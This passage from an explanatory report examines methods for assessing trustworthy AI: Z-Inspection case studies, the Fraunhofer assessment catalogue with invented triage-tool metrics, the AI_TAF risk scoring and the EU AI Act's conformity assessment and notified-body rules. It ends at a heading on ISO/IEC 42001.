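The separate groups noticed different things. Three outside radiologists thought the system graded the disease robustly and had a clear interface, but was sensitive to differences in how technicians take the images. A group of other doctors worried that a low score could falsely reassure a busy clinician, because a collapsed lung needs urgent treatment but does not raise the score. The technical group pointed out that over 90% of the training images came from three manufacturers' machines, and that software updates to those machines, which the hospital does not control, could make the model less accurate. A team of radiologists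 alone might have missed the last two problems.

Merging the reports was much harder. Seven members first grouped the issues under the seven requirements, expecting similar issues to end up together, but the working groups had often filed the same problem under different requirements. The reports also used the jargon of several professions, which made duplicates hard to spot. The team eventually built a language-processing tool to find descriptions with similar meanings, then discussed the clusters until it reached agreement.

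Some issues stayed under two requirements in the final list. Five groups noticed that radiologists could see the system's score before forming their own opinion, which might sway them. This issue appears under human oversight and accountability. The lack of diversity in the training images appears under fairness and technical robustness.

Allahabadi and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different perspectives on problems that everyone recognised. That is fair, and the heading matters little for a list of things to fix. It matters more for comparing systems or scoring them by requirement. Assessors classified the lack of proof that the system helped patients under technical robustness and safety in Brescia, but classified a very similar concern under societal and environmental well-being in Copenhagen. They placed none of the ten Copenhagen issues under accountability, even though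 the paper discusses at length who would be liable for a death. A chart of issues per requirement, like the diagram that the ALTAI web tool draws, would therefore partly reflect who classified the issues.

### How independent is the team?

The initiative calls its assessments self-assessments made together with the owners, but has also described them as independent third-party assessments. Neither label fits well. The owners do not control the outside experts the way a vendor controls a hired consultant, but they take part in the work, supply most of the evidence and sign the results. Blomberg and Christensen, who work for the Copenhagen emergency service and ran the trial of the system, also co-authored the assessment. Four co-authors of the Brescia assessment had a government grant for AI that grades COVID-19 on chest X-rays, as BS-Net does.

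In the accountants' terms, the rules on pay remove the most obvious self-interest threat, but the self-review threat remains. Zicari and colleagues count non-financial interests as possible conflicts, and the outside experts have some of these. They get publications out of each case. They are also building up a method with a registered trademark, and they need owners to keep volunteering systems. This gives the team some reason to stay on good terms with owners, though the pressure is much weaker than on a firm that depends on its clients' fees. In a further tie, the university that built BS-Net also hosts a lab affiliated with the initiative, according to the *Z-inspection® initiative* page of the Trustworthy AI Lab at the University of Brescia.

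The owners don't appear to have softened the published reports. The Copenhagen team wrote that the system had not significantly improved recognition, might discriminate against minorities and might lack a certificate it needed. The Brescia team put the lack of proven clinical benefit first among its five main issues. These criticisms are evidence in favour of the process, but the owners in both cases were public or academic researchers who had volunteered, and the Copenhagen owners had already published their disappointing trial. Owners who expect embarrassing findings can choose not to request an assessment, so these cases provide little evidence of how the process would work with a reluctant company.

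A reluctant owner could also withhold information, and the team would have trouble noticing. In Copenhagen, the team reproduced the trial's results from an anonymised dataset that the owners supplied. This was a useful check on the analysis, but it could not reveal a mistake in how the owners had collected the data.

The rule against vendors also limited what the experts could examine. They had no contact with the start-up and signed no non-disclosure agreement with it, so they never saw how its model worked. They could not retrain the model to test it independently, and they had no figures for the energy used in training. Keeping the vendor off the team was sensible, but refusing all direct contact is harder to defend. A team can question a vendor without giving it a vote, just as financial auditors question a client's bookkeepers. The experts might have had to agree to secrecy in return,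 but they could then at least have checked whether the system could use tone of voice.

Finally, nothing obliges the owners to act on the assessment. In the Brescia case, for example, the hospital at first let radiologists see the system's score only after they had recorded their own judgement. The radiologists asked to see it earlier because that suited their work better, and the hospital agreed. The assessment recommended returning to the original order, but the hospital was free to keep the one its radiologists preferred.

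Zicari and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make an organisation follow their advice, but expect those that volunteer to be open to change. The initiative compares its role to scientific peer review, in which outside experts also give unpaid advice. The comparison is only partly apt, because a journal can refuse to publish a paper whose authors ignore the reviewers, and the authors do not co-write the reviews. Z-Inspection has no equivalent of the journal's editor. The Brescia team seems to have recognised this gap, since it recommended that an external auditor test the model and certify that it met ethical and healthcare standards.

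### Can volunteers keep up?

In its first two years of use, the initiative assessed five systems. Three were the original heart device and the systems in Copenhagen and Brescia. The other two were a tool to help dermatologists understand an AI's judgement of skin lesions and a system that monitors the health of Dutch heathland from satellite images. The experts advised on the dermatology tool while it was still being designed. Two of them disagreed about what it should do, both with good arguments, and the owners rethought its main goal as a result. An assessment at the design stage can change more than an assessment after launch. Independence also matters less at that stage, because nobody is yet using the verdict to sell the system.

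Five careful assessments are a respectable output for unpaid people, but far too few for the number of AI systems in use. If each member of a 15-person team gave ten working days, a hundred assessments a year would take 15,000 days, or the full-time work of nearly 70 specialists, not counting repeat assessments after a model changes. A health service could afford to pay for that work if it thought the results worth having, but it could hardly get that much from volunteers.

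Relying on unpaid members also limits what a team can do. The initiative reports that members' contributions varied in quantity and quality, and that it could not find enough qualified people to review code, check security or attack the systems on purpose to find weaknesses. Companies pay well for this technical work. The shortage leaves the volunteers better at discussion than at direct testing, even though direct testing depends least on what the system's owner tells the team.

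The initiative has tried to grow by training people in the method since 2021 and setting up affiliated labs at universities. Allahabadi and colleagues suggest that a much smaller group would be enough for commercial use. The obvious alternative is to pay the experts, which need not ruin their independence if the money comes from someone other than the owner. A field experiment in Gujarat found that the source of an auditor's fee matters.

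Projects have continued to use Z-Inspection. The Trustworthy AI Lab at Seoul National University lists a 2024 report on a pilot with the Dutch government, which combined the process with the fundamental rights assessment that the government recommends to public bodies using algorithms. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) applied Z-Inspection to a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from a person's genes. The experts helped the developers compare their early design decisions with the EU framework and also considered South Korea's AI law. The process's lack of authority does the least harm in settings like these, where it accompanies an official assessment or is used early in a tool's design.

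Evidence on the results of Z-Inspection is limited. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) states that the process has brought healthcare systems closer to ethical principles and increased trust among those involved, but the work it cites for this is by the founder and his colleagues. A more convincing test would check a year later which recommendations the systems' owners had carried out and whether patients were better off. Neither the Copenhagen nor the Brescia paper reports such a follow-up.

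The same 2025 article argues that a broad ethical assessment can prepare a hospital for the more administrative work of complying with the AI Act. According to its entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the process is likewise expected to complement the Act. It could not replace a legal check, because the initiative has no power to certify anything and both the Copenhagen and Brescia teams left legal compliance out of their assessments. However, its experts can ask whether an AI system is the right solution to the problem at all, which a compliance check may never address.

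## The Fraunhofer catalogue: turning trustworthiness into testable criteria

ALTAI has no pass mark, and Z-Inspection's volunteers struggled to find people who could test a system directly. The AI Assessment Catalog, a manual of more than 160 pages, addresses both gaps. Assessors who follow it define criteria for each important risk, measurable ones where possible, and then check whether the system meets them. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German applied research institute, published the manual in German in July 2021 and in English in January 2023. The English edition, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), is meant for developers as well as assessors. It covers only risks that machine learning creates or makes worse, and leaves matters such as hardware security to existing standards.

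### Dimensions, criteria and measures

The catalogue adapts the EU experts' seven requirements into six dimensions, each divided into risk areas.

| Dimension | Risk areas |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Discrimination learned during development |
| Autonomy and control | Division of tasks between people and the AI; information for users and affected people |
| Transparency | Explanations for users and affected people; explanations for experts; auditability |
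| Reliability | Errors on ordinary inputs; errors on disturbed inputs; inputs the system cannot handle; estimates of uncertainty |
| Safety and security | Accidents caused by malfunction; tampering and outages |
| Data protection | Personal data; business secrets |

Every dimension except autonomy and control also has a risk area for changes after launch.

The assessor first sets the boundaries of the system. When assessing a self-driving car's pedestrian detector, for example, the assessor includes the software that checks its output for consistency but excludes the route planner. The assessor then rates the need for protection in each dimension as low, medium or high, depending on how much damage a failure could do. A low rating ends the examination of that dimension. Fairness might be rated low in a factory system that handles no personal data. Reliability can never be rated low, because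 if wrong outputs did no harm, a program that produced random outputs could replace the system.

This first rating can matter more than any later measurement, since nobody tests a dimension rated low. One of the catalogue's examples is debatable. Poretschkin and colleagues give a face-recognition system for access control a low transparency rating because a human supervisor can look at the person. That check corrects a single error, but an expert would still need an explanation to understand why the system keeps rejecting the same employees.

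If the rating is medium or high, the assessor analyses the risks in each area, sets objectives, and turns them into criteria. The catalogue lists common metrics but prescribes no thresholds, because a figure that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. The BLEU score, for example, measures from 0 to 100 how closely a machine translation matches a human one. A German standardisation roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters.

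The developer then documents measures that reduce the risks. These can concern the data, the AI component (the model and the processing steps directly before and after it), the embedding (the software and hardware around the AI component) or the system's operation. In one of the catalogue's examples, a heat map of the important parts of each image showed that a classifier was recognising ships mainly by the waves around them. The developers retrained it on images with more varied waves. During operation, an automatic check could catch absurd outputs, such as a pedestrian moving at 35 km/h.

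### Is the triage tool reliable?

Fairness can be measured with metrics such as the impact ratio, which compares how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups. Other dimensions can be measured too, as in the example below of the hospital triage tool, where all targets and results are invented. In this simplified version, the tool gives each patient one probability of being critically ill and recommends urgency level 1 or 2 if the probability passes a threshold.

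Reliability gets a high rating here because a wrong recommendation could injure someone. The hospital chooses two metrics from the catalogue's list:

- Sensitivity = critical patients whom the tool flags as urgent ÷ all critical patients
- Specificity = other patients whom it does not flag ÷ all other patients

The targets are at least 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity. Sensitivity alone is not enough, since a tool that flagged everybody would score 100%.

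The assessor runs the tool on 2,000 past patients' records that the developers kept out of training. The tool flags 94 of the 100 critical patients and 406 of the other 1,900. Its sensitivity is therefore 94 ÷ 100 = 94%, and its specificity is 1,494 ÷ 1,900 = 79%, so it meets both targets.

The 94% sensitivity result is uncertain because it comes from only 100 critical patients. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 97%, so the true figure could be below the target. If the tool had flagged 376 of 400 critical patients, the result would still be 94%, but the interval would be about 91% to 96%. A careful assessor would want enough critical cases to put the whole interval above the target.

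Nurses also need to know whether they can believe the tool's probabilities. One of the catalogue's metrics for this is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, the assessor sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, compares the prediction with what happened in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = sum over all groups of (patients in group ÷ all patients) × |predicted rate − actual rate|

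| Predicted risk | Patients | Critical patients | Actual rate | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 1,500 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 |
| 10% | 400 | 44 | 11% | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 |

The total is 0.85 points, well within a target of 2. However, the tool overstates the risk by 10 points for the patients it rates at highest risk, a group too small to push the total over the target. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that such errors can accumulate in particular cases, and suggest checking that the estimates are equally good across relevant groups.

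A full assessment would also cover the other reliability risks. To test robustness, for instance, the assessor could add typing errors to the patients' vital signs and measure sensitivity again.

### Are its explanations true?

Transparency also gets a high rating, because the catalogue's example of a high need is a medical diagnosis that nobody can trace. The triage tool shows the nurse a short explanation with each recommendation. If a second, simpler model produces these explanations because the main model is too complex to explain directly, they may not match the reasons that determined the recommendation.

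The catalogue's term for how well an explanation matches the model's actual behaviour is fidelity. One way to measure it is to check whether the explanation points to the same urgency level as the tool:

Fidelity = explanations that imply the tool's actual recommendation ÷ all explanations tested

The hospital sets a fidelity target of 90%. In a test of 500 cases, 465 explanations match, so fidelity is 93%, above the target. But Poretschkin and colleagues advise assessors to look especially at cases where the system is wrong. The tool recommended the wrong level in 40 of the 500 cases, and only 24 of those explanations match, so fidelity is just 60% in the cases where nurses most need the explanations to help them notice a mistake.

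The catalogue also describes a check for explanations that only look informative. Developers retrain the model on data with randomly assigned labels, so it can't learn anything useful, then generate explanations for the new model. If the new explanations resemble the originals, the explanation method probably reveals little about how either model works.

Even a faithful explanation may not help a busy nurse. The catalogue therefore suggests a study with people whose qualifications match those of the real users. One possible criterion is that "a significant proportion" of them confirm that the explanations are clear, but the assessor has to decide what proportion is enough. A stronger test would be whether the explanations help nurses catch the tool's errors.

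### The final weighing

A missed criterion does not automatically fail the system. The assessor records it, then judges the remaining risks in each dimension as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. The verdict follows from three rules:

- If the risks in any dimension are unacceptable, the system is not trustworthy.
- If the risks are negligible in every dimension examined, it is trustworthy.
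- If some risks are non-negligible but acceptable, it can be trustworthy only if those risks are hard to avoid without making another dimension worse.

If the hospital considers the unfaithful explanations an acceptable risk because nurses also see the patient, the third rule applies. The developers might show that a simpler model, which they could explain exactly, would catch only 85 of the 100 critical patients. This would be a real conflict between transparency and reliability, and the tool could still pass. But if a better explanation method would solve the problem without affecting accuracy, the tool would fail, even if the method were expensive.

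The Fraunhofer catalogue is much stricter than ALTAI, but it still depends heavily on judgement. A developer could, for example, set a target that its tool already meets. The catalogue puts the criteria before the evidence and requires reasons for each target, but outsiders can be confident that the targets came first only if someone recorded them before the test.

A system can also pass before launch if the developer has planned adequate monitoring. A later assessment would check whether the hospital carries out the plan.

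The method is also limited because it generally assumes one AI component per application. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest detector, in which one model's transcript feeds another model, does not fit this assumption, and neither do today's teams of AI agents. An assessor could examine each model separately, but the catalogue does not address how the models interact.

### The trouble with averages

The catalogue's procedure does not produce an overall score, though buyers and managers might like one. Averaging the dimensions could hide a serious weakness. If a system scores 0.9 on five dimensions and 0.2 on the sixth, the average is (5 × 0.9 + 0.2) ÷ 6 = 0.78. If the low score is for reliability, a triage tool with that average could be missing most heart attacks, even if it protects patients' data very well. Raising the other five scores to 1.0 would lift the average to 0.87 without making the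 tool any better at detecting heart attacks.

Reporting the lowest score instead would show the weakness, but it would give this system the same rating as one that scored 0.2 on everything. It would also depend on 0.2 meaning the same for privacy as for reliability. Weighting the dimensions doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody has to choose the weights, and a strong score can still offset a weak one. Setting a separate minimum for each dimension avoids most of these difficulties, though the result is harder to put on a label.

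### AI_TAF: multiplying risks

Seralidou, Kioskli and colleagues (2025), in *AI_TAF*, calculate a score for each threat to a system. Their AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework rates three things from 1 to 5: how often the threat occurs, how vulnerable the system is to it, and how badly it would affect the relevant dimensions of trustworthiness, on average. The risk is the product of the three:

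Risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

The maximum risk score is 125. Scores up to 24 are low, 25 to 50 medium, 51 to 75 high, and above 75 very high. The framework then lowers the risk by one level if the team in charge has at least "medium" maturity in handling trustworthy AI, and otherwise raises it by one. If the organisation has information about likely attackers, the framework adjusts the risk again, lowering it by one level if the team's rating is higher than the attackers' and raising it by one if the team's is lower.

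Considering the team makes sense, since the same system is safer with people who can notice and correct its mistakes. But the adjustment is generous, because even a team rated "Medium" gets a reduction in risk. That is the second-lowest of five ratings, and the framework describes such a team as having "significant gaps".

Seralidou and colleagues illustrate the method with a small online shop's customer-service chatbot. The shop's only administrator has a high maturity rating and the likely attackers a very high one, so the two adjustments cancel out. The shop plans to deal fully with very high risks, postpone high ones until the next year, and accept the rest.

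One threat is model extraction, in which attackers copy a model by sending it many queries. Its score is 2 × 4 × 4 = 32, which is medium on the framework's scale, but the published results label it very high, so the shop would spend money on a risk it had decided to accept. Another threat is data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt the training data. The example gives the chatbot's vulnerability as 3 in one place and 4 in another, so the risk is either 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 (high) or 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 (very high). Whether the shop acts now or next year depends on which value it uses.

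Such slips are easy to correct, but the formula has more serious problems. A threat rated 5 occurs twice a year and one rated 1 occurs once in ten years, so the first is 20 times as frequent but counts only 5 times as much. A frequent nuisance (5 × 4 × 1) gets the same score as a rare disaster (1 × 4 × 5). Averaging is again a problem, because a threat with an impact of 5 on fairness and 1 on robustness gets a middling 3.

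Seralidou and colleagues acknowledge that the score can only rank risks and advise readers to look at its three components as well. They had not yet tried the framework in live projects.

### Ranking the parts of a system

The researchers behind *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* adapt two algorithms from web search. They draw an AI system as a network, with arrows that connect aspects of a requirement, such as accuracy, to the components involved. The first algorithm, PageRank, gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes point to it:

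PR(p) = (1 − α) ÷ N + α × sum of [PR(q) ÷ L(q)]

Here N is the number of nodes, the sum covers every node q that points to p, and L(q) is the number of arrows leaving q. The factor α, usually 0.85, controls how much the arrows matter.

The second algorithm, TrustRank, replaces the first term with (1 − α) × S(p). S(p) is 1 for nodes that a person has chosen to trust and 0 for all others, so trust spreads along the arrows from the chosen nodes. Both algorithms repeat the calculation until the scores nearly stop changing, and scale them so that they add up to 1.

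A component with a high PageRank score and a low TrustRank score is central to the system but poorly connected to anything trusted. The researchers recommend monitoring such components. The method could also help an assessor decide which components to examine first.

However, it has a basic flaw as a measure of trustworthiness, because nothing in the formulas reflects how well a component works. In the researchers' hypothetical network for technical robustness, accuracy in the same system scores 0.099 if the assessor trusts all four aspects of the requirement, 0.185 if the assessor trusts only accuracy and reliability, and 0 if the assessor trusts only reliability and the fallback plan. Even if the assessor trusts every node, accuracy scores 0.03, while one component scores 0.18 because of its position in the network.

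The researchers present the method as less subjective than self-assessment, though they concede that the choice of trusted nodes is subjective. Someone also has to decide where the arrows go. The calculation is objective once those choices are made, but a reader who sees only the final scores could easily overlook how much the scores depend on the choices.

### Who may use the catalogue

Developers can use the Fraunhofer catalogue to document their own systems, and an expert can then judge whether the documentation is plausible, complete and appropriate. An independent expert can also run new tests, which Poretschkin and colleagues say gives more assurance than relying on the developer's results.

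The Fraunhofer catalogue describes "unbiased and expert assessment" as a proven way to establish trust, but its instructions for the procedure and the final verdict don't explain how to show that an assessor is unbiased. They set no rules on who pays the assessor or which ties to the developer are acceptable. The catalogue does call for someone inside the organisation to confirm the outcome and take responsibility for the remaining risks.

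Measurable criteria make up for part of this. Two assessors who run the same triage tool on the same 2,000 records should both find a sensitivity of 94%, whoever pays them. Bias can still affect which records and targets are chosen and whether a missed criterion is excused, but an outsider can examine these decisions without repeating the whole assessment.

### From pilot projects to MISSION KI

There is little public evidence on how well the catalogue works. In its foreword, Andreas Pinkwart, a former economics minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, reports that Fraunhofer's scientists successfully used it in pilot assessments with companies. He does not say what they found or whether the companies changed anything.

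The catalogue later helped shape a German quality standard from MISSION KI, a federally funded initiative that ran from May 2023 to December 2025. According to an interview published by eco, a German internet industry association, the initiative presented a first version in October 2024. It presented the finished standard in November 2025. The standard is voluntary and meant for systems below the EU AI Act's high-risk threshold, especially those of start-ups and smaller companies.

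According to the OECD's catalogue of tools, the Fraunhofer catalogue was one of three main sources for the test criteria in the MISSION KI standard. Companies again rate how much protection each of six dimensions needs, then grade their system from A to D on detailed points. They combine these grades into a rating for each criterion, which must reach a minimum that depends on the need for protection, with a high need requiring an A. A good result on transparency therefore can't make up for a bad one on reliability, although combining grades within a criterion could still hide a weak point. The result applies only to the version assessed and lapses if the system, its purpose or its circumstances change significantly.

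The standard is less demanding about who assesses the system, since assessors can come from inside or outside the company and external validation is optional. Passing means only that the documented measures seem appropriate, and the standard does not quantify the remaining risk. Yet VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), a press release from a German technology association that helped write the standard, recommends the results to companies as proof of quality for investors, customers and public tenders. A buyer would need to ask who assessed the system and to see the evidence.

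Other partners in the project included Fraunhofer IAIS, the consulting firm PwC Germany and TÜV AI.Lab. In February 2026, VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* offered to help companies evaluate their systems and promoted the standard as a way to demonstrate safety and reliability. VDE knows the standard well, but it also has an interest in companies finding it worthwhile, and a standard that many systems failed would be harder to promote. The OECD entry lists no use cases yet, so it doesn't show how strictly companies or outside assessors apply the grades.

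## The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001: checks by outside bodies

ALTAI, Z-Inspection and the MISSION KI standard are voluntary. The EU's AI Act will require an assessment of AI systems it classes as high-risk before anyone may sell or use them in the EU. The provider is responsible for the assessment. This is the company that markets the system under its own name, having developed it or had it developed. Most providers of these systems will do the assessment themselves, but a minority will need a notified body, a testing or certification organisation that an EU member state has designated to check products.

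Companies can also pay an outside body to certify them under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification is voluntary and covers the organisation rather than the AI systems it makes.

### What the Act requires

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways, according to *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026). The first is that the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product already requires a third-party check, as it does for medical devices and lifts. The second is that the system's purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

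A provider can still decide, without prior approval, that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must register the system and document its reasons, which the authorities may ask to see.

The main requirements are in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces with the latest changes in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

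- Risk management: the provider identifies and reduces foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- Data: the training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider has examined them for bias.
- Technical documentation: the provider can show how the system meets the requirements.
- Logs: the system records events automatically.
- Information: the instructions tell deployers (the organisations that use the system) how accurate it is and where it fails.
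- Human oversight: people can understand, supervise and overrule the system.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: all three are at a suitable level for the system's purpose.

The provider also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures and responsibilities for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

After the sale, the provider must also collect data on how the system performs in use, correct or recall it if it breaks the rules, and keep its documentation for ten years. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, within ten if someone has died, and within two if the incident is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

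A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Systems that continue to learn don't need one for changes that the provider described in advance and included in the first assessment. A vendor could therefore plan to retrain a triage tool every month without repeating the assessment. This is practical, but it makes monitoring after launch much more important.

### How few systems need an outsider

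The European Commission's *Article 43* page contains the rules for the eight areas in Annex III. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rules for products in July 2026. Its official text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Type of system | Route |
|---|---|
| Biometrics: remote identification, categorising people, recognising emotions | The provider may choose either route if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise it needs a notified body |
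| The other seven areas in Annex III | Internal control by the provider |
| Products under 11 EU laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys | The procedure in the product law, which often involves a notified body |
| Systems that fall under both Annex III and one of those product laws | The procedure in the product law |

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow one are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In biometrics, every provider needs a notified body until the standards are complete, after which providers can assess themselves. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a third-party assessment by applying standards, but for a high-risk AI system those standards must also cover the AI Act's requirements.

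Only one of the eight areas in Annex III can involve a notified body. The Act's preamble limits the role of professional certifiers "at least in an initial phase" because they have more experience with product safety than with the other risks of AI. The Commission can later extend the notified-body route to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

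Jacobs and colleagues found a more troubling gap in the rules for products. Under the AI Act, an AI system in a product is high-risk only if product law requires a third-party check. Medical device law waives that check for most custom-made devices, including some whose errors could kill. An AI safety component in such a device is therefore exempt from both the outside check and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. All four researchers work for Germany's national accreditation body, which has a professional interest in outside assessment, though they write in their own names. Their affiliation matters little here because anyone can check the finding against the two laws.

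### Internal control: an admissions tool

Suppose a company sells software that ranks university applicants. Education is one of the seven areas with internal control, so the company follows the three steps in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of that part of the Act. All the findings below are invented.

First, the company verifies its quality management system. It discovers that nobody is responsible for reporting serious incidents, and appoints someone.

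Next, the company compares its technical documentation with the requirements. The tool correctly predicts whether students will pass their first year in 88% of cases, but in only 79% for applicants with foreign school certificates. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so the company decides that 79% is good enough if the instructions disclose it and advise universities to have a person read those applications.

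Finally, it checks that the development process and the monitoring plan match the documentation. Its engineers retrained the model after writing the accuracy report, so they repeat the tests.

The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules), and registers the system in a public database, all without any outside examination.

The company may also want to know whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic group. Developers of the Parkinson's models discussed earlier could not check this fully because of limits on collecting data about ethnicity. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data if they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. The amended text on EUR-Lex extends this permission, under similar conditions,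 to deployers and to some systems that are not high-risk. The permission removes a legal obstacle, but it doesn't help if ethnicity was never recorded.

Internal control is stricter than ALTAI in that the company needs evidence for its answers. A national authority can demand that evidence later and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which gives the company a reason to be careful. But the company still decides for itself that 79% is acceptable. It also examines its quality management system only once, because, as Jacobs and colleagues note, this route has no equivalent of a notified body's repeated checks. The authorities would probably investigate only after a complaint or an incident, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software was the reason.

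### A notified body: the triage tool

The checks required for the hospital triage tool can depend on its legal category. Annex III lists emergency patient triage among the essential services, which would mean internal control. But software that informs treatment decisions can also be a medical device, and if its errors could seriously harm patients, medical device law normally requires assessment by a notified body. Under the 2026 amendment, the medical device procedure applies when a system falls into both categories. The assessors of the Copenhagen cardiac arrest detector could not establish whether it was a medical device. Under the amended Act, that classification could determine whether an outside body must examine such a system.

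If the triage tool is a medical device of this kind, the vendor chooses a notified body and submits an application with its documents. The steps come from the European Commission's *Annex VII*, which was written for biometric systems and now largely applies to products as well.

The notified body begins with the quality management system. It might ask who is allowed to change the urgency thresholds and how the vendor learns about patients the tool rated wrongly. It then examines the technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data, ask the vendor for more tests, and run its own tests if the vendor's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model.

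In the earlier invented example, the tool's explanations were much less faithful when its recommendations were wrong. The vendor's documents might give only the overall faithfulness figure. A good examiner would also ask for the figure on wrong recommendations, and could require a better explanation method before approving the tool. Neither the Act nor a European standard yet sets a minimum percentage, so a different notified body might accept the same result with a warning to nurses.

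If the tool passes, its approval lasts for a limited time, at most five years for products under the AI Act. The notified body continues to audit the quality management system and may test the tool again. These continuing checks are the main advantage over internal control, especially for a system that changes.

For some products, the original Act required an examination of the AI system but not of the organisation behind it. Jacobs and colleagues warned that the Commission's first proposal for the 2026 amendment would create the opposite problem by allowing some notified bodies to check the organisation without examining the system. Legislators closed this gap before adopting the amendment, and the final law requires both checks.

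### Article 31, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 31* page sets out what notified bodies must be like. Independence takes up much of it.

| Paragraph | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The body is a legal entity in a member state, has adequate resources and cybersecurity, and is organised in a way that gives confidence in its results |
| 4 | It is independent of the provider, of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors |
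| 5 | The body, its top managers and its assessment staff take no direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and do not represent those who do; they avoid any activity that might compromise their judgement, consultancy in particular |
| 6 | It has documented procedures to protect impartiality throughout the organisation |
| 7 | It keeps what it learns confidential, and so do its subcontractors |
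| 8 | It takes account of the provider's size and sector and the system's complexity |
| 9 | It carries liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability |
| 10–11 | It works with integrity and competence, and has enough expertise of its own to judge work done by outsiders |
| 12 | It coordinates with other notified bodies and keeps up with standards |

The rule on competitors in paragraph 4 goes beyond the usual meaning of independence, and would exclude a university laboratory with a rival triage tool. The same paragraph sensibly lets the body use assessed systems that it needs for its own operations, such as a face-recognition lock that it has tested.

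The ban on consultancy is broad. It clearly prevents a notified body from advising a vendor on how to pass an assessment and then carrying out that assessment. But it sets no waiting period before a newly hired examiner can assess a company that he or she used to advise.

Offering training can also compromise an assessor's independence. The testing company DEKRA advertises help with biometric systems "from training to formal conformity assessment". General courses on the law are compatible with independence, and certifiers in other fields commonly offer them, though even these give the assessor some reason to keep the customer happy. A trainer who starts to solve a particular client's problems is no longer independent.

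Article 31 has no rule on how notified bodies pay their staff. This is surprising, because Decision 768/2008, the EU's template for product laws, bans tying the pay of top managers and assessors to the number of assessments they carry out or to the results. Medical device law also bans pay that depends on results, and this would cover the examiners of the triage tool. For a face-recognition system, the authorities would have to rely on the general duty of impartiality in paragraph 6 of Article 31. A bonus for each certificate would surely breach that duty, but a bonus for bringing in repeat business is harder to judge.

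The article also has no limit on how much of a notified body's income may come from one client.

### The timetable, and who is ready

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III systems and by a year for products. The dates below come from the amending law and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

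| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules apply to systems in Annex III |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under existing product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they were already on the market when the rules began |

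Legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. They also kept a generous exemption for older systems. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without an assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives a company with a finished product an incentive to sell one unit before that date. The exemption is less useful for software that needs frequent redesign, and it ends in 2030 for sales to public authorities.

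CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, approved EN 18286, a standard on quality management, in June 2026, according to their page *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The standard can help a provider show that its procedures are sound, but it does not specify how many heart attacks a triage tool may miss. It creates a legal presumption of conformity only if the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

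Member states have also been slow to name the authorities the Act requires. By August 2025, each had to name an authority to police AI systems already on the market and a notifying authority to designate notified bodies. A survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, found that only nine states had named both by 17 June 2026.

Several companies are preparing to become notified bodies for biometrics. DEKRA announced that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it, and BSI, the British standards and certification company, obtained temporary accreditation from the same council in March (BSI, 2026). Accreditation is evidence of competence, but a body needs more than that before it can start. *Notification*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a state must also verify and designate the body and notify the Commission and the other member states.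 Customers could easily mistake accreditation for permission to start, since DEKRA's marketing describes its accreditation as authorisation to perform assessments.

The bottleneck may be serious for medical devices. Team-NB, an association of medical device notified bodies, warned that designation under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027, which would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Its members have an interest in the matter because they would benefit from a simpler procedure, but the member states' slow progress makes the warning plausible. The final law gives some relief by allowing existing medical device bodies to assess AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026 if their independence and competence have already been checked. They can also use a single application for both designations.

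### ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the organisation

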